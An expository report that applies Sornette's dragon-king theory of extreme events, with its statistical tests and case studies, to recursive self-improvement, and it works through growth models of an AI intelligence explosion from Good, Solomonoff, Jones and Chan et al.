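# Recursive Self-Improvement as a Dragon-King Mechanism

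## What it means to call self-improving AI a dragon king

A dragon king is an extreme event in a system, produced by an amplifying mechanism that the system's ordinary events lack. It is larger than the sizes of those ordinary events would suggest, and measurable changes in the system may precede it. Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich, developed the idea to describe events such as the rupture of materials, stock-market crashes and epileptic seizures.

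Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, however much of the work people still do. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term this broadly, even for loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. He lists minor examples that already exist: AI systems have found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped to write the code of new AI systems. He argues that under certain conditions the loop might produce an "intelligence explosion", a rapid escalation of AI capabilities. Calling recursive self-improvement a dragon-king mechanism means claiming that such an explosion would differ in kind, not only in size, from earlier AI progress.

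### Power-law tails and black swans

Human heights cluster around a typical value, and the tallest adult is only a few times as tall as the shortest. The sizes of cities, earthquakes, solar flares, wars and personal fortunes can be far more extreme, and all appear to follow power laws, according to *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. A distribution has a power-law tail when, for large x, the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−μ), where μ is a fixed positive number. A larger μ means the chance falls faster.

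In many countries, μ is close to 1 for cities. If 100 cities in such a country have more than 100,000 inhabitants, about 10 should have more than a million and about one should have more than ten million. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the number of cities tenfold, however large the cities already are. For earthquakes in a region such as California, μ is about 2/3 when size is measured by seismic moment, a rough proxy for energy, so a tenfold increase in size cuts the number of events by a factor of only 4.6. A bell curve thins out far more quickly. Observations at least four standard deviations above the average are roughly 700 times rarer than those at least two above it.

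Such tails make many scientists pessimistic about predicting extreme events. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) describes their reasoning that large and small events probably have the same kind of cause because they belong to the same distribution. On this view, a great earthquake starts as a small one and keeps growing. Seismologists can estimate how often earthquakes of a given size should occur, but they can't tell which small earthquake will become a large one.

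Sornette links this pessimism to the "black swan", a term the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized. Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, gives a black swan three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable. In a footnote to an edition of the same prologue, headed *On the Plumage of Birds*, he adds that a black swan "is not an objective phenomenon" and depends on what the observer knows. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators.

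### Dragon kings

Sornette's disagreement begins with cases that break the pattern, such as Paris. The sizes of other French cities follow a power law with an exponent near 1, but Paris is several times larger than that law predicts. Sornette treats Paris as evidence of a separate cause, not as an outlier to discard. In his account, centuries of centralised government gave the capital an increasingly pivotal role that other cities lacked.

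*Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) defines dragon kings as extreme events that do not belong to the same population as the others, and attributes them to amplifying mechanisms that are not fully active in the rest. "King" refers to the kings of certain countries, who are many times richer than the distribution of their subjects' wealth would predict, and "dragon" refers to an animal with powers beyond those of the rest of the animal kingdom. Size alone does not make an event a dragon king. The largest earthquake on record may be exactly as large as the power law predicts, and researchers need statistical tests to tell such an event from a dragon king.

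A separate mechanism also gives forecasters something to look for. If amplification builds up over time, it may leave traces before the extreme event, whereas an event that differs from others of its kind only in its final size gives no such warning. But even a real precursor does not guarantee a catastrophe. Sornette says that his method for financial bubbles can predict when a bubble will end but not whether it will end in a crash, since some bubbles end in a plateau or a slow decay.

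Sornette uses "black swan" for an extreme event that has the same mechanism as small events and cannot be foreseen, and "dragon king" for one that has its own mechanism and can be foreseen to some degree. The two categories can overlap, because Taleb's three attributes of a black swan concern what people knew beforehand and how they explained the event afterward, not its mechanism. If nobody measured a dragon king's precursors, it would also be a black swan to everyone it surprised.

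Sornette and Ouillon also have a practical objection to the black-swan view. They argue that if catastrophes in human-controlled activities are pure surprises, no one can be responsible for them, but that people can be held accountable if experts can diagnose the events in advance. This argument also applies to AI developers, but only if an intelligence explosion would have detectable warning signs.

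### Positive feedback and Good's argument

The mechanism at issue in self-improving AI is positive feedback, in which an increase in some quantity causes it to increase further. In negative feedback, an increase holds back further increase. *Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) illustrates negative feedback with a pair of sheep on an island. The flock grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as the sheep compete for grass, and settles at the number the island can feed. A financial bubble is an example of positive feedback because a rising price attracts buyers, who push it up further.

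Human population has had feedback of both kinds. People eat food as sheep do, but they have also invented farming and fertilisers, which raise the number of people the land can feed. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) reports that the population took more than 1,600 years to grow from about 300 million to 600 million, 123 years to go from one billion to two, and 47 years to go from two billion to four.

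The statistician I. J. Good applied the idea to machines. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he expected that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

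Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills in the steps. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any human. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any they can design, including itself. The same reasoning applies to each machine that follows. Chalmers attaches two conditions. Intelligence must be something that can be compared between systems, and nothing, such as a war or a deliberate ban, must stop the machines from using their abilities.

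Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect his argument. Its weakness is that it leaves open how large each improvement is and how long each one takes. If the first machine gained ten points on some scale of ability and each successor gained half as much as the one before, every machine would be better than its designer, but the total gain would never exceed twenty points. Good's conclusion depends on improvements that don't shrink in this way, and for an explosion in any ordinary sense, they would also have to come quickly.

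Chalmers treats speed separately from intelligence, and credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with the 1985 argument for a "speed explosion". If AI systems design the chips they run on, and each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of work as they experience it, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. Speed could explode this way even if the systems became no more intelligent, and in principle they could also become more intelligent without getting faster.

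### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, while under hyperbolic growth the doubling times shorten so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In the table, both kinds of growth start at a level of 1 and first double after 12 months. Each later doubling also takes 12 months in the exponential case, but only half as long as the one before in the hyperbolic case.

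| Doublings completed | Level | Exponential: month reached | Hyperbolic: month reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 60 | 23.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 17 hours before month 24 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 240 | about 1 minute before month 24 |

The exponential series eventually passes every finite level, but it is never infinite. In the hyperbolic series, successive doublings take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum approaches 24 months without exceeding it. After t months the level is 24/(24 − t), so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. At month 24 the formula divides by zero, and mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. Someone who only counted doublings could not tell the two series apart at month 12, but could at month 18, six months before the singularity.

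Doubling times can keep shrinking without leading to a singularity. If the nth doubling took 12/n months, the doublings would take 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on, but their sum would grow without limit, so growth would not reach infinity at any finite date. Growth is superexponential when its relative rate keeps rising, and hyperbolic growth is the special case that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Ord emphasizes this distinction because the equations economists usually apply to self-improving AI leave out the cases between exponential and hyperbolic growth.

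Nobody has to believe that growth will actually become infinite. In the table, the twentieth doubling would have to take about a minute, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects such a curve to hold to its end. Chalmers notes that physics limits both speed and intelligence, though he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near those limits. Johansen and Sornette treat a singularity as a mathematical idealisation that foreshadows a change of regime, in which the system switches to different dynamics. If a hyperbola fits for a while, it implies that the present way of growing cannot continue past a certain date, but it doesn't show what would follow.

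Sornette and Cauwels describe a bubble as faster-than-exponential growth, driven by positive feedback, that ends abruptly in a change of regime. Solomonoff's chip designers follow the same kind of curve, which connects the study of dragon kings to the study of intelligence explosions. But the similarity is weak evidence that the two are the same kind of event, because many processes can produce a hyperbola for a while.

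### Three claims in one

The dragon-king thesis about AI combines three claims, which call for different evidence.

The amplification claim is that better AI speeds up AI research, and the additional research improves AI enough to speed up research again. If AI assistants doubled the pace of research only once, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating, so the claim would not hold. Researchers can state the condition for continued acceleration exactly with growth equations, and can measure inside AI laboratories how much of the work AI systems do and how much that work adds.

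The excess claim is that the result would go beyond what one would predict from ordinary AI progress, so it needs a baseline. For Paris, the baseline is the other French cities. AI has no comparable population of past explosions, so the nearest substitute is a trend fitted to earlier advances. How much counts as excess depends on whether one fits a straight line, an exponential or something steeper.

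The precursor claim is that the process leading to the explosion would change some measurable quantity before the explosion occurs. Spending on computers might rise in the years before an explosion for reasons unrelated to AI improving itself, but that rise would be little help in predicting one.

Each claim could be true while the others are false. The loop might amplify itself without pushing AI beyond the baseline, either because a limit stops it early or because the existing trend already includes it, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. AI capabilities might also rise far above the trend without a loop, if human researchers made one great discovery. Precursors might appear without an explosion following, as with Sornette's bubbles that end in a plateau. And a loop might amplify itself and carry AI far beyond the trend without usable warning, because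 the early stages looked like ordinary progress or because only people inside a few companies could measure them. That explosion would have the mechanism and size of a dragon king, but it would be a black swan to almost everyone outside those companies.

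## How dragon kings arise and how they are tested for

Many systems consist of parts that build up tension slowly and release it suddenly at a threshold. A geological fault stores stress until it slips, and a neuron accumulates signals until it fires. Each release can push neighbouring parts over their own thresholds, so a small event sometimes grows into a cascade. Sornette uses a phase diagram to map how such systems behave, with the strength of the coupling between the parts on one axis and the diversity of the parts on the other.

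Cascades vary widely in size, following a power law, when the parts of a system are weakly coupled or differ greatly. If the parts are strongly coupled and alike, they synchronise, and large events of similar size recur at fairly regular intervals. Li, Sornette and colleagues (2024), in *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*, describe a mixed region between these two, where power-law cascades occur alongside occasional bursts in which much of the system moves together. They interpret these bursts, the dragon kings, as synchronisation that begins but fails to become complete.

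Researchers can change the coupling between neurons in a brain, which they can't do with faults in the Earth's crust. Sornette reports an experiment in which Osorio and colleagues gave rats a convulsant drug and used the dose as a stand-in for coupling. In nine rats on low doses, the energies of the seizures followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest doses they could tolerate, the smaller seizures still followed a power law, but there were more very large seizures than it predicts, and these came at nearly regular intervals. This is better evidence than a single outlier, because the excess appeared when the experimenters raised the coupling. They didn't vary the diversity of the neurons, so the experiment covers only one axis of the diagram.

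### From positive feedback to a large final event

Positive feedback can produce a dragon king without any synchronisation. Li and colleagues take the case of a bar under a constant pulling force. As damage thins the bar, the same force acts on a smaller cross-section, so the stress rises and the damage speeds up. With A for the cross-section, F for the force and n for a positive number, they write

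dA/dt = −(F/A)^n.

In the solution, the cross-section is proportional to (t_c − t)^(1/(n+1)). It reaches zero at a finite time t_c, when the stress F/A becomes infinite. If n is 1, the bar takes three quarters of its life to lose half of its cross-section and loses the rest in the last quarter.

In a real bar, other processes take over close to t_c, and the most obvious limit is the bar's finite size. Before the bar breaks, small cracks give off bursts of sound whose energies follow a power law. The final break releases many times more energy than any of these bursts. On this account, a dragon king occurs in place of a finite-time singularity when a real system reaches its limits. Sornette and Ouillon describe similar models of populations that destroy the resources they live on. In some of these models the population booms and then crashes, and in others it goes extinct at a finite date.

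But positive feedback doesn't always produce a dragon king. Papers with many citations tend to attract more. If papers gain citations in proportion to the number they already have, citation counts follow an ordinary power law. If they gain them faster than that, Li and colleagues write, a few papers collect a fixed share of all citations, however many papers there are. Sornette and Ouillon report a study of 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s in which those with more than 1,500 citations were too numerous to fit the power law. Their citations had also grown unusually steadily, which is separate evidence that something different was happening to them. The amplification claim about AI also depends on how strong the feedback loop is.

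### Six proposed cases

Sornette presents evidence from six systems.

| System | Ordinary events | Proposed dragon king |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | Other cities in the country | A capital such as Paris or London |
| Breaking materials | Bursts of sound from small cracks | The final rupture |
| Turbulent fluids | Small changes in velocity | Intense pulses that keep their shape as they travel |
| Financial markets | About 99% of falls from a peak to the next low | Major crashes |
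| Epilepsy | Smaller seizures | Very large seizures under strong coupling |
| Earthquakes | Smaller earthquakes near a fault | Earthquakes that rupture the whole fault |

The evidence is stronger for some of these cases than for others. Breaking materials are the clearest case, because experimenters can break many samples and nearly always find the same gap between the last event and the rest. The turbulence result comes from a simplified model of a fluid, and the pulses stand out only when researchers compare the distributions at several scales. Seismologists dispute the earthquake case.

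Sornette's explanation of Paris was historical. Yukalov and Sornette (2012), in *Statistical Outliers and Dragon-Kings as Bose-Condensed Droplets*, offer a mathematical one, borrowed from the physics of very cold atoms, which collect in the lowest energy level. They assume that a city's attraction falls exponentially with its rank. If it falls slowly, one formula covers every city, and for large cities that formula is close to a power law. Once the rate of decline passes a critical value, the formula no longer fits the largest city but still fits the others. The model shows that a power law and a single giant can coexist, but data are needed to determine whether France is past the critical value.

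Whether dragon kings appear in financial data depends on what counts as one event. The 28,415 daily returns of the Dow Jones index between 1896 and 2000 show no sign of one. Sornette argues for using drawdowns, which are cumulative losses from a peak to the next low, instead of daily returns. He imagines a crash made up of three successive daily falls of 10%. A 10% daily fall happens on the Nasdaq about once in four years, or once in 1,000 trading days. If the days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen once in a billion trading days, or about four million years. Markets have had many crashes of that size within decades, so the daily losses in a crash must depend on one another.

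Johansen and Sornette fitted one curve to about 99% of the Nasdaq's drawdowns over 20 years. The few largest lay far outside it, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all the drawdowns came from the same distribution at the 99.9% level. Across the markets they studied, two-thirds of such outliers were crashes that followed bubbles, which is consistent with positive feedback, but the other third need another explanation. Dependence between losses doesn't establish a special mechanism for crashes either, because large losses will also cluster if markets simply alternate between calm and nervous periods.

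### The DK-test and the U-test

*Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (Pisarenko and Sornette, 2011) introduces two tests that can detect even one dragon king among a few tens of events. The null hypothesis in both is that all events above some threshold h, including the largest, come from a single power law with exponent μ.

Under that hypothesis the quantity ln(size/h) follows an exponential distribution, and the gaps between ranked events then have a simple pattern. The gap between the largest and the second largest averages 1/μ, the next gap averages half of that, the next a third, and so on. Multiplying each gap by its rank therefore gives numbers with the same average. The DK-test uses this as follows:

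1. Choose the threshold h, keep the n events above it, and decide how many of the largest, r, are under suspicion.
2. Take ln(size/h) for each event, rank the results and compute the gaps. For the smallest event, use its distance from the threshold.
3. Multiply each gap by its rank.
4. Divide the average of the first r products by the average of the others. Call the ratio T.
5. Look up T in the F-distribution with 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom. This gives the p-value, the chance of a ratio at least this large if the null hypothesis is true.

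The exponent cancels out of T, so the tester doesn't need to know it. Pisarenko and Sornette count a p-value below 0.10 as a sign of a dragon king and one above 0.90 as a sign of a "negative dragon king", meaning that the largest events are smaller than the power law predicts.

The numbers in this example are invented. Eight events exceed a threshold of 100, and the largest is the suspect.

| Rank | Size | ln(size/100) | Gap | Rank × gap |
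|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 4.09 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| 2 | 420 | 1.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 270 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 160 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 135 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 120 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 110 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

The last seven products average 0.80, so T is 2.66/0.80, or about 3.3. With one suspected dragon king, the p-value is (1 + T/(n − 1))^(−(n − 1)), which here is 0.066. The largest event is 14 times the size of the second, but a pure power law would produce a ratio this large about once in 15 samples. If the largest event were 2,000, it would still be almost five times the size of the second, but the p-value would be 0.18.

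The U-test compares each event with the fitted line instead of comparing neighbouring gaps. The tester estimates μ from the events not under suspicion, then calculates, for each rank, the chance that the event at that rank would be at least as large as the one observed. In the example, μ is estimated at about 1.25, so the chance that any one event exceeds 6,000 is 60^(−1.25), or 0.6%, and the chance that the largest of eight does so is 4.7%. This calculation treats the estimate of μ as exact, so the p-value is only approximate when there are few events.

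### Results that change with the definition

Pisarenko and Sornette applied the tests to the cities of 13 countries and to the agglomerations of six. An agglomeration is a city together with its continuous suburbs. The table shows some of the results, with the lowest U-test p-value among the ten largest places.

| Places compared | U-test, lowest p | Dragon kings by the DK-test |
|---|---|---|
| British cities | 0.098 | London |
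| British agglomerations | 0.52 | None |
| French cities | 0.12 | None |
| French agglomerations | 0.145 | Paris (p = 0.007) |
| German cities, 55 largest | 0.43 | None |
| German cities, 15 largest | 0.0006 | Up to four |
| US agglomerations, 39 largest | 0.27 | None |
| US agglomerations, 14 largest | 0.099 | Up to three |

The DK-test identifies Paris as a dragon king only when its suburbs are included, and London only when its suburbs are excluded. Either way of measuring a city is defensible, but getting both results requires measuring the two cities differently. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which a dragon king is a real feature of the country's history.

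The German and American rows show that the result depends heavily on where the tail starts. Berlin looks ordinary among the 55 largest German cities. When the sample shrinks to the top 15, the fitted exponent rises from 1.3 to 4.5, so the curve predicts that the number of cities falls much faster with size, and the four largest cities all exceed it. Pisarenko and Sornette accept this point and suggest defining a dragon king relative to a stated number of smaller events. That makes each result precise, but it also makes the label less meaningful, since many large events will stand out from some set of neighbours.

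The same dispute has arisen over finance. Sornette and Ouillon describe a test by Janczura and Weron, who fitted a curve only to the upper tail of Nasdaq drawdowns, from the top 10% to the top 1%, and found no outliers. When they fitted a curve to all the drawdowns, most of the largest 10% were outliers. Sornette and Ouillon reply that this confirms their view, because it reveals two regimes, and the upper one must have its own mechanism. The results do reveal two regimes, but they don't show that the upper one has its own mechanism, because a curve of the wrong shape would also fail in the tail. Their interpretation would also make a tenth of all drawdowns dragon kings, far more than a few exceptional crashes.

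Small samples make it hard to determine the shape of the curve. Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, point out that over a limited range a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, can pass for a power law. They also say that dragon kings are hard to tell from ordinary large events because they are rare. Among Russian cities, for example, the DK-test identifies Moscow and Saint Petersburg as dragon kings, while the U-test finds none. Pisarenko and Sornette concede that a log-normal curve might fit the other large Russian cities better. If so, their DK-test would not apply.

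A further objection is that Pisarenko and Sornette picked the threshold and the number of suspects after studying the plot, and tried many different numbers of comparison gaps. The DK-test corrects for the fact that the largest of n events is bound to be large, but not for these choices. Even without them, a cut-off of 0.10 would produce about one false dragon king across 13 countries. The DK-test found dragon kings in two countries, Britain and Russia, leaving aside the second German sample.

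The tests can also miss real outliers when there are several, an error called masking. Suppose the invented sample had a second giant event, of size 5,000. The gap at the top would almost vanish, and the p-value for the largest event alone would rise from 0.066 to 0.89. Testing the two giant events together would lower the p-value to 0.085, but the tester has to know there are two. The opposite error is swamping, in which a true outlier makes an ordinary event beside it look abnormal. Li and colleagues rate the DK-test as severely prone to both errors and recommend other statistics when there may be several outliers.

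### The dispute over earthquakes

Some seismologists believe that a fault, or a segment of one, tends to break along its whole length in "characteristic" earthquakes of similar size. In narrow strips around several Californian faults, such large earthquakes appear more often than one would expect from the frequency of smaller ones. Critics answer that the excess disappears when one analyzes the region as a whole.

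Li and colleagues illustrate the problem using the magnitude 8.0 Wenchuan earthquake of 2008 in China. They drew circles of five sizes around it, from 100 to 2,000 kilometres in radius, and looked at periods of 10, 20 and 30 years. By eye, the earthquake stands out in 14 of the 15 combinations, all except the largest area over the longest period. Each of these windows is centred on the earthquake and therefore includes it, but a small window leaves out many of the events it should be compared with.

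Chance can also produce large gaps. The seismologists Main and Naylor warn that the largest event from a power law can be ten or more times the second largest. By the gap formula, the ratio exceeds 10 with probability 10^(−μ), or about one in five for the earthquake exponent of 2/3. At Parkfield in California, Sachs and colleagues extrapolated from smaller earthquakes and expected the largest to have a magnitude of about 5.65. The largest, in 2004, had a magnitude of 5.95. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so a record that should contain an average of one event above 5.65 should contain an average of half an event above 5.95. If earthquakes were independent, the chance of at least one that large would be about 39%.

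The idea has also done badly as a forecasting tool. Earlier Parkfield earthquakes had seemed so regular that scientists gave a 95% interval for the date of the next one, but it came more than ten years after the interval ended. Kagan and Jackson checked wider forecasts against later earthquakes and found no support for them. In Japan, hazard calculations based on separate fault segments made a magnitude 9 earthquake in the Tohoku region seem practically impossible, but one struck in 2011 and broke at least three segments.

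Sornette and Ouillon concede that there is no irrefutable evidence of dragon kings in the sizes of earthquakes, and that current uses of the characteristic-earthquake idea cannot be supported. Their argument now rests more on mechanism. Li and colleagues cite computer simulations in which some ruptures stop by themselves, at magnitudes of at most about 6 to 6.5, while others run on until they meet a strong barrier. If real faults behave this way, the largest earthquakes could have their own amplifying mechanism. The amplification claim is therefore plausible for earthquakes, but the excess claim remains unproven because nobody has yet separated the two groups in earthquake records.

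### The population the tests require

Both tests need a population of comparable events. Pisarenko and Sornette recommend using about 20 to 30 events in the DK-test. The events must be of one kind, measured in one way, independent enough for the formulas to hold, and from the same period of observation. Sornette and Ouillon criticise a study of the Colorado River that added a flood from more than a thousand years ago to 42 years of measurements. A longer record usually contains a larger maximum, so the ancient flood would look extreme beside the modern ones even if nothing unusual had caused it.

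Both tests require smaller events of the same kind, one to compare gaps and the other to extrapolate a line. Nobody could apply either test to an intelligence explosion without first deciding which events are of the same kind.

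## Growth models in which AI research speeds itself up

Researchers can examine the amplification claim without data on past intelligence explosions. They write one equation for how AI progress depends on research and another for how research depends on AI, then work out whether the two together make growth accelerate.

### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff built an early model of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The cost of computing was then halving about every four years, and he credited this to a community of at most several thousand scientists and engineers. He reasoned that if machines did as much research as that community, the halving time would fall to two years.

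Let C be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with C = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units such that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. Solomonoff's equations are then

dC/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 C.

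The number 0.173 is (ln 2)/4, which makes x double every four years while C stays at 1. Spending adds researchers, more researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing lets the same spending add researchers faster. For any positive R, C reaches infinity at a finite date. By Solomonoff's figures, this singularity takes about 4.6 years to arrive if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long.

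Solomonoff considered R = 0.1 realistic. He guessed that 10,000 machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost 100 million dollars by about 2025, and he imagined spending 10 million dollars a year on them. He thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years, though he did not take the infinity at the end of that period literally. He worried about the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling, since past declines had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

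Another weakness of his second equation is that it implies a research community of fixed size can halve the cost of computing every four years forever. Ord points out that the real trend has needed more and more labour as the easier improvements ran out. The model leaves this out, which makes a singularity too easy to reach.

### The idea production function

Economists had a similar problem. Many growth models of the time implied that economies with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrialised countries contradicts this, and he modified the theory to fit. Recent work on AI borrows the central equation of his model, the idea production function:

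dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

In Jones's model, A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ describes how the rate of new ideas depends on the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have trouble coordinating.

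The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can raise A by the same percentage every year, as in Solomonoff's second equation. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If β is above 1, even the absolute amount shrinks. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares this last case to fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. When β is below 1, earlier discoveries make each researcher more productive in absolute terms, an effect the paper calls "standing on shoulders".

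Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the relative growth rate, g = δL^λ/A^β. If L stays fixed, g falls as A rises, and each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. For g to stay constant, L^λ and A^β must grow at the same pace. If the number of researchers grows by n per cent a year, L^λ grows by about λn per cent and A^β by about βg per cent, so

g = (λ/β)n.

The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, is the percentage growth in A that each 1% of growth in research labour can sustain. In Jones's model the labour comes from the human population, and better ideas do not by themselves produce more researchers, so long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows.

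### When better software means more researchers

That changes if AI systems do the research. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems have taken over all of the work. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. Labour is then proportional to A, or L = kA, where k depends on the computers available. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

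dA/dt = δk^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = cA^(1+ε),

where c = δk^λ and ε = λ − β.

The rule g = (λ/β)n explains why r = 1 is the threshold. Suppose r is 1.2 and the artificial workforce is growing by 10% a year. This workforce growth can sustain 12% growth in A, which makes the workforce grow by 12%, which can sustain 14.4% growth in A, and so on. If r is 0.8, growth instead fades from 10% to 8% to 6.4% and so on. At r = 1, the workforce grows just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth is exponential. Since ε = β(r − 1), ε is positive exactly when r is above 1.

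The singularity date follows in three steps.

1. Rearrange the equation to give the time needed for each small gain in A: dt = dA/(cA^(1+ε)).
2. Add up these times from the starting level A₀ to some later level A. For any ε other than zero, the total is t = (A₀^(−ε) − A^(−ε))/(εc).
3. Let A grow without limit. If ε is positive, A^(−ε) shrinks to zero, which leaves t* = 1/(εcA₀^ε).

If ε is zero, the total in step 2 is ln(A/A₀)/c instead. This grows without limit as A grows, so A does not become infinite at any finite date. The same is true if ε is negative, because A^(−ε) then also grows without limit.

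The quantity cA₀^ε is the initial relative growth rate of A, so t* is 1 divided by the product of ε and that rate. If A starts growing at 10% a year and ε is 0.5, the singularity is 20 years away. The hyperbolic series at the beginning of this report, which reached infinity after 24 months, is the case where ε is 1 and the initial rate is 1/24 a month.

The stretched bar from the study of dragon kings follows the same equation. The stress S on the bar grows at the rate dS/dt = S^(n+2)/F, which is hyperbolic growth with ε = n + 1. In the bar, ε is always above 1, but for AI research it may not even be positive.

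This report uses r for λ/β, but Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The difference is easy to miss because both versions of r have their threshold at 1 and are nearly equal when β is close to 1. For other values of β they can differ more. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, λ/β is 1.4 but Ord's r is 1.2.

The next table shows how strongly the results depend on r, with β set to 1 (so ε = r − 1) and an assumed first doubling time of 4.5 months.

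| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months to complete ten doublings | Months to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 91 | None |
| 1.0 | 1 | 45 | None |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 34 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 26 | 35 |
| 1.4 | 0.76 | 17 | 19 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 9 | 9 |

Raising r from 1.0 to 1.1 creates a singularity, but it shortens the time for A to grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, only from 45 months to 34. Crossing the threshold therefore matters much more for the eventual outcome than for the first few years. A loop slightly below the threshold could still produce an enormous improvement if it started at a fast pace.

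### Chan et al.'s calibration

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers into this model. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, as did employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper assumes that AI systems do all AI research, holds the supply of computers roughly constant and ignores bottlenecks from computing power and data. It uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of another team's central estimates for three areas of AI research. These values make r about 1.39 and ε 0.39.

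Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. For the length of the first, Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. They ask when progress would become ten times as fast. This takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. The time for nine doublings is

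4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The table follows the calculation, with a little less rounding.

| Doublings completed | Software efficiency | Months for that doubling | Month reached | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 |
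| 5 | 32 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 |

Chan and colleagues' 17 months is the time to a tenfold speed-up, when A grows about ten times as fast as today. Summing all the doublings puts the singularity at 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or 19 months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that this date depends on what "doubling every 4.5 months" means. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, A reaches infinity after 19.00 months. If the phrase instead describes the initial growth rate, about 15.4% a month, the first doubling takes only 3.94 months because the rate starts rising at once. The singularity then comes after 16.65 months, before Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up. Li, Gao and colleagues present both dates as illustrations, not forecasts.

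A more serious question is whether λ can be 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6. In Ord's account of Jones's equation, λ is at most 1, because extra researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r drops to 0.99 and the model no longer produces a singularity.

But lowering λ alone may be the wrong correction. In an economy that grows steadily, we can observe only the growth of ideas and the growth of research labour. Because g = (λ/β)n, these determine the ratio of λ to β but neither exponent separately. Someone who trusts the ratio of 1.39 and assumes that λ is 1 should therefore lower β to 0.72. Then ε is 0.28, and the singularity comes after about 26 months instead of 19. r determines whether there is a singularity, but the date depends on the difference between λ and β and on the starting pace.

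Artificial researchers might also cooperate better than people. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued that making a machine n times as large would multiply its scientific output by much more than n. Human scientists share ideas through the narrow channel of language, while each part of a large machine could have rapid access to all the information in the other parts. This is a reason to think λ could exceed 1 for machines even if it doesn't for people. But Chan and colleagues say that duplicated effort and the difficulty of dividing up valuable research might slow the loop. Nobody has observed a large, fully artificial research community, so any value of λ for one is a guess.

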